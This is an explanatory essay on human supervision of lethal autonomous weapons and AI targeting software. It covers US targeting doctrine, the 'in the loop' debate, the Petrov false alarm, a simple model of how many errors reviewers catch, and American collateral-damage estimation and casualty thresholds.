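# Human supervision of lethal AI systems: how it is meant to catch errors and why scale can weaken it

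## Who supervises a weapon, and at which point

Human supervision of lethal AI means that a person checks the targets a machine proposes, or watches a machine that can attack by itself, and has the power to stop the attack. Governments and armed forces present this as a safeguard because targeting software is known to make mistakes, some of which kill people who took no part in the fighting if nobody steps in. The safeguard's value depends heavily on the stage at which the person supervises and what they can see at that stage.

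An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. One example is the Patriot air-defence missile system in its "auto-fire" mode. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some people count landmines. So far armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and settings.

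A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to people. The American example is the Maven Smart System, which connects sensor feeds, weapons platforms and algorithms with their operators. The law lecturer Elliot Winter reports in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that an executive at Palantir, which built the system, called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran.

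### One target, from detection to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through all six quickly. Planned targets get longer preparation, in which staff build a file on each target, check it and add the target to a list.

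Teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) include a sample target sheet for a strike on a military headquarters with a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb. The strike is meant to weaken a force that is attacking civilians in Tripoli.

The first step is to notice the headquarters. On the sheet, the reports come from human sources and intercepted signals. A decision-support system could instead sift many such feeds at once and flag the building. An analyst then decides whether to send the detection forward for quick attack, hand it to the planners, keep looking, or throw it out. If the building turns out to be a hospital or a school, it goes on the no-strike list, a register of places that the law or the commander's own rules protect.

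In the next step, identification, analysts point more sensors at the place to confirm what is there and its exact location. If the target can move, someone has to keep it in view from then on.

The next step is target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the intelligence agencies and leave too little effort for the doubtful cases. A commander requests it for targets that are at high risk of mischaracterization or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, and the agencies' answer is not binding. Vetting is the most direct check on whether the building is really a headquarters, but it may not happen if nobody already doubts that it is.

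Legal review is part of what the doctrine calls validation. Staff, advised by a military lawyer, ask whether the attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how soldiers may use force). They can also approve the target with restrictions.

The Tripoli sheet includes a restriction, "Night time attack only." The reason is almost certainly the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. The sheet gives the estimate as "D:250, N:12", which probably means 250 casualties by day and 12 by night. The person doing the estimate changed the hour of the attack rather than approving or blocking the target, and if the figures are right, that spares more than two hundred people.

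The file then goes to a commander for approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that a number alone should not decide the matter, and they send the most sensitive cases up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Identification continues after approval, while the aircraft is on its way, and a pilot or controller who sees a change on the ground can still call off the attack. Assessment after the strike comes too late for anyone the bomb has killed, but it is when a military can find out that it was wrong.

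The doctrine allows a shorter process when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons. Its crew can then go from finding a target to attacking it with much less coordination and a shortened approval. Analysts, lawyers, damage estimators and a commander might all review the headquarters on the target sheet, while a truck that appears on a road that afternoon might get a fraction of that attention.

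### In, on and out of the loop

The person's position is usually described in relation to "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, which distinguish weapons by what happens if the person does nothing.

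A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only after a person approves. A Patriot battery in manual mode works this way, since the machine detects and selects the incoming object and the operator decides whether to fire. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. The same Patriot battery falls into this category when it is set to auto-fire with a crew watching the screen, even though its missiles are unchanged. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene. A landmine is a crude example, because no one can call off the explosion once the soldiers who laid it have left.

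Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop these labels, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the speed and holds the wheel is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but only on it if the loop means keeping distance from the car ahead. His more serious objection is that the labels set no minimum standard, so "in the loop" covers both a commander who spends an hour on a file and one who clicks "approve" without opening it.

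The American directive has a similar boundary problem, because how it classifies a weapon depends on what counts as a person selecting a target. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected it, and a missile that then homes in on those tanks is only "semi-autonomous". But if the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon chooses which tank to hit, and the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

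### When a recommendation is as good as an order

On paper, a decision-support system always keeps a person in the loop. Israel's Lavender, the best-known case, marked Palestinians with suspected links to armed groups as potential targets, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. In Andersin's (2025) reconstruction, in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, intelligence analysts reviewed the recommendations and passed some on, and a military commander made the final decision. She warns that the reporting is thin and hard to verify. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine published by an association of Jewish lawyers, describes similar Israeli rules, under which AI helps gather intelligence early on and people, including legal advisers, corroborate the results later.

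A reviewer with a long queue, little time and no information beyond what the software displays will find it easiest to approve its recommendations. If the reviewer approves every one, the strikes are the same ones the software would have carried out had it controlled the weapons itself. Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They attribute the problem more to the arrangements around the software than to its code: who may authorize a strike, how fast recommendations arrive, and whether the software connects directly to a weapon. In some experimental programmes it does, so the AI cues the weapon automatically and the person has even less to do.

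An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills no one unless a person believes it and acts on it. Designers therefore make autonomous weapons safer by limiting what types of target they can attack, for how long and over what area, and by including a way to shut them off. They make decision-support systems safer by making it easy for users to question or discard the output. A commander who finds that reviewers are approving every target without properly checking it can also give them more time or fewer targets without changing the software, a remedy that isn't available for an autonomous weapon already in flight.

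Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge the legality of its attacks in advance, and that judgment may no longer hold if the weapon operates for hours in an area where people move around. With a decision-support system, a person judges the legality of each attack separately, and the concern is how much they may rely on the system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review the legality of new weapons they develop or buy. Autonomous weapons plainly qualify, but it is unsettled whether targeting software does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that it should when it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

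### What the reviewer is checking for

Three legal duties apply to every attack, whatever machine is used. They appear in Articles 48 to 57 of the same protocol. The ICRC also counts them as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm to civilians. For the target in the Tripoli sheet, the attacker must determine whether the building is a headquarters (distinction) and whether the advantage of destroying it would justify 12 civilian casualties, or 250 (proportionality).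 Precaution is the reason to wait for dark if an attack at night would work as well.

Most of the argument about speed concerns the meaning of "feasible". A staff that has three minutes per target can honestly report that it did all it could in that time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) rejects that defence when the force deliberately shortened the time for verification. Allies also disagree on some details of the duty. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), tells planners who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one with the least risk of collateral damage, but the United States entered a reservation to that wording.

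A reviewer might catch four kinds of mistake, and each takes different evidence to expose. The first is misidentification. The machine, or the analyst before it, may mistake a clinic for a headquarters, or an airliner on radar for a hostile aircraft. A reviewer can catch this by looking at the object again or by checking the no-strike list.

A targeting system may identify the wrong person. Facial recognition, which Andersin thinks Israel may feed into its targeting software, returns only a probability that two images show the same face, so somebody has to decide how high that probability must be to count as a match. A lower threshold wrongly matches more strangers, while a higher one misses more of the people being sought. The system can also identify a person correctly but misclassify him as a fighter because his phone records or contacts resemble a fighter's, and checking his face again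 will not catch that error.

The information may be out of date. For example, a building may have been a headquarters last year, but the soldiers have since moved out. This error is hard to spot because the original identification was correct and the file looks sound. Only newer information will reveal it. American doctrine says that the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before approval, especially if much time has passed since validation.

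The target can also be correct while the estimate of civilians around it is too low. The estimate might be twelve people near a headquarters at night, when sixty are sheltering there. Someone has to watch the site shortly before the attack to discover this.

A reviewer cannot catch commanders' deliberate decisions as errors. If the rules accept a dozen civilian deaths for a certain kind of target, a strike that kills a dozen has gone as planned, however a court might later judge it.

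A reviewer can also have the right evidence and misuse it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which the reviewer acts on wrong advice from the machine, and omission errors, in which the reviewer fails to notice or act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which the reviewer rejects the machine's advice when it is right. This can also kill people, for instance when an officer who has seen too many false alarms ignores the software's correct warning that there is a school beside the target.

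### "Meaningful human control"

Diplomats and campaigners often use this phrase to mean adequate supervision. In its broadest sense, it means that people can reasonably foresee what a weapon will do and can control its effects. Few governments would object to that, but they disagree about nearly everything more specific.

Institutions describe the required human role in different terms. The ICRC calls for "meaningful human control", the Pentagon's directive for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, in April 2026, for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Proposals also differ on how far a person must be able to intervene. Winter cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund in which they range from the ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". An air-defence crew in auto-fire mode might be able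 to cancel or suspend an attack, but it would not have direct control at all times.

Some specialists doubt that "meaningful human control" is the right place to start. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) argues that the analysis should begin with how militaries actually choose and attack targets. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, suggests that the phrase may not be the best way to describe the human role. DiNapoli recognises much the same complexity but wants the phrase to replace talk of loops in American policy. People would exercise control at several stages, starting with software development. He thinks the Pentagon already works to such a standard, though in a disjointed way.

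In November 2026 governments gave the UN expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The mandate concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so it probably doesn't cover a decision-support system that lists names for an analyst to approve, however little time the analyst has for each name.

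## How a human check is supposed to stop wrongful strikes

People who want a human check on lethal machines expect it to prevent wrongful deaths in several ways, though a person who is good at one may be useless at another. A reviewer can take a second look at the evidence, and may know something about the place or the moment that the machine has no data on. The reviewer can also refuse an immoral order or use of the weapon, and can stop a machine that malfunctions. Finally, someone has to answer for a strike that kills the wrong people, which should make that person more careful beforehand.

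### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides the human part in an attack into three roles. The essential operator is a person the weapon needs in order to hit its target. The moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the harm to people nearby. The fail-safe can change or halt the attack if the weapon starts to fail or the situation differs from what people expected.

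His example of all three at once comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia, using coordinates from the air operations centre. One jet launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers from the aircraft using an infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds from impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church, and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

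The officer guiding the weapon judged that the target did not justify hitting a church, and called off the attack after it had begun. The officer had an up-to-date picture of the target, which the planners had lacked. A crew member with only the coordinates would have had no reason to stop the attack.

Automation removes the operator's role first. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself, and Scharre expects machines to outdo people at many other tasks in war. He thinks the human roles of moral agent and fail-safe will be far harder to automate. After dropping such a bomb, a crew could still fill both roles if it had a data link to the bomb and a view of the target just before impact. With only the data link, it could abort the attack but would not know when to do so.

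Requiring a person to approve each attack can be worthwhile even if that person misses the first mistake, because they can still stop the same fault from causing more. An autonomous weapon with that fault could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might be doing so at the same time. Scharre compares the person to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading before one bad trade sets off thousands. He points out that Patriot crews in the loop still shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, but quickly regained control and prevented more shootdowns.

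A person can stop a wrongful strike from being repeated only if somebody notices that the first one was wrong. An air-defence crew that has hit a friendly aircraft will probably hear about it within minutes. An analyst who approved a strike on a house may never learn who was inside, and so may keep approving strikes on houses for the same reasons.

Scharre's model of good design is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software finds and tracks the incoming rounds and marks off a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. Before the system fires, an operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the airspace is clear. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator is there to handle whatever the designers did not foresee. Scharre adds that without training and a culture of active participation,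 operators are in the loop "in name only".

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The standard example of a person rightly doubting a machine involves a warning system rather than a weapon. Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, followed by four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and that protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. He instead telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after twenty-three minutes, he knew he had been right. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

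Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He had been told many times in briefings that an American nuclear attack would be massive, but his screen showed five missiles. Ground-based radar, which detects missiles once they rise above the horizon, had found nothing. He knew the system well because his main job was refining its software, and the Soviet military had put it into service the year before although it was not fully ready. The strength of the alert bothered him too, because it had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that was possible. He was also partly guessing, and describes "a funny feeling in my gut" in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

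Accounts differ on what Petrov did. The BBC says he decided not to report the apparent launches to his superiors. Russia Matters and Peace Magazine say the alert went to the General Staff automatically, and he added his judgment that it was false. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. Several command centres above his would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces at the time planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, rather than launch on a warning. But Petrov could not be sure what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm, and insisting that the computers were wrong took courage.

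Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place, and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." That is fair, but Petrov had more than human judgment. He also had sensors that did not depend on the satellites, a firm idea of what a real attack would look like, and an engineer's knowledge of how the system might fail. He had one alarm to assess, and no rule limited how long he could take.

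His own account also suggests that luck played a part. He put the odds that the warning was false at 50-50. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, the check worked that night only because he was on duty. People tell the story because his judgment was correct, but an officer who dismissed a real attack as a glitch would have made much the same kind of judgment. The case therefore shows that a person can catch such an error, but not how often people do.

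### Counting the errors that get through

The question of how often can be put into a formula:

**Wrongful strikes that get through = N × e × (1 − c)**

N is the number of targets the machine proposes. The error rate, e, is the share of those proposals that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops.

In an invented example, a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 100 wrong proposals lets 20 through, while one who catches 20% lets 80 through. In both cases the armed force can truthfully say that a person approved every strike.

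Even a low error rate can produce many wrongful strikes when a system handles many targets. Scharre imagines officials hearing that a weapon has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side. A Pentagon advisory board put the number of potential encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in the millions, and at that scale the weapon could still cause hundreds of such attacks in a major campaign. Human reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the number of targets rises, if the same staff have to check more of them.

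The 80% figure depends on the reviewer being able to see what is wrong. Suppose half of the 100 errors come from data that the reviewer also relies on, such as an old record that still lists a building as a barracks. The software proposes the building because of that record, and the reviewer checks the same record and agrees. All 50 errors of this kind get through. The reviewer still catches 80% of the other 50, which is 40. The overall catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, and 60 wrongful strikes go ahead.

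Under the independence condition, a reviewer can catch an error only if they have some evidence that does not carry the same error. If s is the share of errors that come from data the reviewer shares with the system, and d is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches, then the share of all errors caught is c = d × (1 − s). When s is one half, even a flawless reviewer lets through 50 of every 100 wrongful strikes.

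Shared data also limits what a second reviewer can add. If no errors come from shared data, a second reviewer who is as good as the first and does not tend to miss the same things reduces wrongful strikes from 20 to 4. If half the errors come from a record that both reviewers consult, the second reviewer reduces the total only from 60 to 52.

| Invented case: 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong | Wrong proposals caught | Wrongful strikes that get through |
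|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 80 | 20 |
| One reviewer who catches 20% | 20 | 80 |
| One reviewer who catches 80%, except that half the errors come from shared data | 40 | 60 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 80%, no shared data | 96 | 4 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 80%, half the errors from shared data | 48 | 52 |

In the last case, a new drone image or a call to someone who knows the street would help more than a third signature. The F-15E crew got this kind of evidence from the camera in the weapon's nose, and Petrov got it from ground radar.

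The formula leaves out most of what a moral agent does. Suppose a reviewer refuses a correctly identified target because too many civilians would die. If the armed force's rules would have accepted those deaths, the formula omits them from the harm the reviewer prevented. The formula also counts strikes rather than deaths, so a wrong strike on an empty truck counts the same as one on a full school.

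### What refusals cost

A reviewer's catch rate means little unless we also know how often the reviewer refuses correct targets. A reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of the errors, but in the invented example would also refuse 900 correct targets. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each proposal would, on average, catch half of the errors and refuse 450 correct targets.

Even a good reviewer may refuse quite a few correct proposals. A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 wrong proposals but also refuses 10% of the 900 correct ones will refuse 90 correct targets, more than the number of errors caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of the refusals. Often a wrong refusal may delay a strike by an hour while someone checks again. But the refused target might be a launcher that fires on a town the next morning, and a C-RAM operator who wrongly refuses to fire at an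 incoming mortar round may get people on the base killed within seconds. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre in Hawaii, holds that restraint can itself be "ethically costly" when leaders accept foreseeable and avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe.

The possibility of wrong refusals also complicates the idea that accountability makes reviewers careful. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that commanders need a way to override autonomous weapons, and that a person who overrides one should bear responsibility if the intervention was unjustified and made things worse. They would excuse anyone whose decision was reasonable in the circumstances. Even so, an operator who fears an inquiry has a reason not to intervene, unless allowing a wrongful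 strike is just as likely to lead to one. Petrov received an official reprimand for mistakes in his logbook after he correctly overruled his computer.

### Is control before launch enough?

Wood (2026), in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that a weapon can be under adequate human control with nobody watching it, because people can establish that control before deployment by limiting what the weapon can do. For example, a weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down an apartment block, and one with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away.

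Wood considers an autonomous anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when farm vehicles are not in use but enemy tanks still are. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop is what matters.

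In terms of the formula, he wants to reduce e without relying on c. One advantage is that the people who set the limits can do so calmly and with expert advice, rather than making the same decision eighty times in a shift. Armed forces also already accept weapons that nobody can supervise to the end, including anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that home in on a target after launch. Wood argues that requiring direct human control over every attack would rule out many anti-missile defences that few people object to.

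Limits set in advance can fail if conditions change after launch or were never as the commander believed. For example, a farmer might plough at night because rain is coming. Such limits protect people from weaknesses that somebody has thought of, whereas Scharre values the human fail-safe mainly for failures that nobody anticipated. The designers of the Soviet satellites did not foresee the problem of reflections from clouds, and rewrote the program to filter them out only afterwards.

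How much this matters depends on the setting. Wood's case is strong for an hour's patrol over empty sea, where surprises are unlikely, but much weaker in a city, especially if the weapon looks for people rather than tanks. Wood also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning once deployed. If nobody supervises the weapon live, a commander who sets careless limits will not discover the mistake until the weapon has finished operating.

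### Do machines err less than soldiers?

A more ambitious argument is that removing people from the decision to strike will save lives. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He reviews decades of psychological research on cognitive and social bias, physical limits and the effects of fear and anger, and concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than people do. He also doubts that compassion is much of a safeguard, because he thinks stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

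Heller's list of human failings applies to reviewers as well as riflemen, so it is also a reason to expect reviewers to catch only a small share of errors. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight can work as a backstop in something like traffic management, where errors are visible and people can revisit a decision. It argues that oversight corrects fewer errors in a crisis, when people must decide quickly and with incomplete information.

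Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller makes the same mistake in reverse by comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They want him to judge autonomous weapons by how they actually behave. The systems that worry them would find targets by searching large amounts of data that may be incomplete or wrong, and developers often test such systems on limited or unsuitable samples. Schwarz and Renic also cite reports of people approving up to 80 software-suggested targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

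The reply's claim that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed environments was already debatable in May 2025 and is hard to defend now. Its point about data holds up better, because even a more capable model can propose the wrong building if it relies on an outdated record. The 80 approvals an hour are a problem for both sides. They suggest that armed forces will use targeting software for speed, as Schwarz and Renic fear, but also that the human check can be minimal, which supports Heller's argument.

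The formula shows a gap in Heller's argument, at least where it concerns reviewers. Suppose a much better machine gets only 1% of its proposals wrong. With nobody checking, 10 of its 1,000 proposals lead to wrongful strikes, half as many as the worse machine produces with a good reviewer. But if the better machine also had a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors, only 2 would get through. If machines come to err less than soldiers, that is a reason to stop using soldiers as operators. To justify removing the reviewer as well, Heller would need to show that the reviewer does more harm than good, perhaps by acting too slowly or refusing too many correct targets. That is easy to believe for defences against incoming missiles, but not for a planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow.

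Heller concedes that autonomous weapons could make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer soldiers and perhaps fewer civilians would die in each war. He calls this the most persuasive objection, though he considers it an objection to modern warfare in general. So the number of strikes (N) could rise while the error rate (e) falls, and the total number of wrongful strikes could rise or fall.

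Some of the disagreement is about whether a human must make each decision to use force, regardless of error rates. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who held that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heller answers that a human has already decided by choosing what kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack. Schwarz and Renic do not accept that setting parameters is the same as deciding to kill a particular person, since Heller admits that nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will engage. Heller also objects that a rule like Heyns's would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. He is right about that, but some critics accept this consequence, so better test results would not change their minds.

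### Will people learn when to trust the machine?

Scharre proposes combining people and machines rather than choosing between them. In 2016 he cited chess, where teams of a human and a computer had beaten either alone. Computers have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing. Scharre partly anticipated this, noting that it was already true of very fast games. Chess may be a poor guide to the human's role as a fail-safe, because a chess computer sees the whole board and the rules never change. But Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in war AI will direct the humans in such teams.

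Some defenders of autonomous weapons accept that automation bias exists, but expect it to fade as soldiers train with the systems and learn where they fail. Petrov's case gives this some support, because his familiarity with the satellite system was one reason he was suspicious of it. These defenders add that soldiers also defer too readily to other soldiers, and that nobody has shown that deferring to machines is worse.

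Jensen and Sharp expect the opposite, that people will hesitate more to overrule a machine as it proves more accurate, because they will suspect that their own judgment is at fault. With the invented numbers, that suspicion would often be correct. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly refuses 10% of the correct targets. If 10% of the machine's proposals are wrong, the reviewer refuses 170 out of 1,000, and 80 of those refusals, or nearly half, are correct. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer refuses 107, and 8 of those refusals are correct.

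Anyone who tracked the results would find that more than nine in ten of their doubts about the better machine were mistaken. They would naturally conclude that they should stop doubting it, and then the 8 wrongful strikes would go ahead as well. Whether preventing those 8 strikes is worth refusing 99 correct targets depends on how much harm each wrongful strike would do.

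## Why larger expected harm brings more review, and where that rule stops working

Armed forces check a proposed target most closely when they expect the strike to kill many civilians. Such a strike may break the rule of proportionality, so lawyers want to see the file. It may also cause outrage at home and among allies, and senior officers and politicians would have to answer for it, so they prefer to make the decision themselves. It tends to need more aircraft, planners and crews, and any of these people might notice a mistake or object. The file therefore goes to more senior people, who have larger staffs and can ask for another drone flight or a second opinion. The review takes longer, and reviewers should be most likely to catch the mistakes that would kill the most people.

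If this is right, reviewers who stop only 40% of wrong proposals might still prevent most of the wrongful deaths, as long as the strikes they miss are small. But that depends on the forecasts being roughly accurate, on senior people catching more errors than junior ones, and on most of the danger coming from large strikes.

### How American forces sort strikes by expected harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American version of this practice. The Pentagon has since released this instruction, but a later version is classified.

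The core no-strike list protects certain places regardless of how much harm a strike is expected to cause. They include hospitals, civilian schools, refugee camps, dams, water supplies, nuclear power stations, religious sites and embassies. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate can change a place's status, for instance because the enemy is storing weapons in a school. Exceptions apply to troops under fire from the building, and to urgent strikes when intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack.

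For everything else, an analyst estimates the collateral damage in up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst marks out the area around the target where the weapon could do unacceptable harm and looks for civilian buildings or other protected objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the analyst goes up a level and tries to shrink the area by restricting the weapon.

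| Level | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that someone has identified the target, checks whether civilians also use it, and marks out an area wide enough for almost any conventional US weapon |
| 2 | Redraws the area for precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | Redraws it for a particular warhead, fuze and method of delivery |
| 4 | Redraws it for a weapon that usually has to burst underground or inside the target, assuming that civilians nearby are indoors |
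| 5 | Estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure, and compares the number with the threshold |

At the first three levels, the area ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the test is whether the blast would do less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings.

The level 5 estimate uses tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day, in the evening and at night. The day and night figures on the Tripoli target sheet probably came from these tables. Staff who have watched the place and know its routine can use what they saw instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count". The method leaves out cars and pedestrians that pass by unpredictably, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as a hidden arms store going off.

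Each operation's rules of engagement set the threshold and specify who may approve what; the instruction does not assign a rank to each level. A Just Security article by people who have served in military operations gives the example of a strike that might kill two civilians. The rules might require a one-star general to approve it, while a lower-ranking targeting team could approve a strike with no expected civilian deaths. A forecast above the threshold makes the target "sensitive", and unless someone has delegated the authority, the target goes through a separate review that can reach the Secretary of Defense or the President. A target can also be sensitive for other reasons, such as a risk of poisonous fumes or damage across a border.

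Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, and they show that more senior approval does not guarantee slower review. The estimation method does not cover them, and only the President can order their use. But a President warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to decide.

Conventional strikes have a similar problem when the target is about to disappear or troops are in a firefight. A controller on the ground, a forward observer or the aircrew can then make a quick estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode" that can increase the risk, but they also say the estimation method should never be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. According to Just Security, civilians are always at greatest risk when there is little time to deliberate.

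### The civilian casualty threshold

According to one officer, the threshold began partly as a way to stop lawyers from blocking strikes. Defense Daily traces its history to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, when an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, recalls that a military lawyer in Florida forbade the shot because four people were around Omar and nobody could prove they were bodyguards rather than civilians. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

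Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set acceptable numbers in advance. Gersten explains that if the number was six and there were four people near the target, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers could "stand down". He says the threshold was meant to reduce argument about strikes below it. The arrangement also sent strikes above the threshold to someone more senior.

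The number varied with the war and the target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but in the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it was zero for most targets until the United States relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander.

Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, sometimes needed permission to exceed the threshold. He describes waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and says Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the senior review caught nothing in those cases. Having to ask might still have had some effect, because an officer who must wake a general will probably look first for a smaller bomb or a better hour, and will not ask at all if the case is weak. But that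 benefit came from the effort of asking, and an officer who knows the answer is always yes has less reason to prepare the request carefully.

The Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found such thresholds "effective or useful". Gersten objects that a fixed number cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat, where commanders have to judge proportionality. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and did harm by slowing the campaign, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

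Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch group PAX on protecting civilians, doubts the threshold for a different reason. He says the Pentagon has not compared its forecasts with the number of people who died, and that the forecasts he worked with in 2003 relied on old Iraqi census figures. A limit of 10 expected deaths is of little use if a strike forecast to kill 8 people could kill 40. He prefers a wider programme of training, tracking casualties, investigating them and learning from the results.

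Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch wanted to keep a threshold, or something like it, because it forced officials to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept before a campaign began. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, adds that officers who direct air strikes from far away have little contact with the people below and need something to make them think about the consequences. He says there is strong evidence that lower thresholds lead to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but the evidence is hard to interpret because commanders who set a low threshold may also be more careful in other ways, and they may raise it when the fighting reaches a crowded city.

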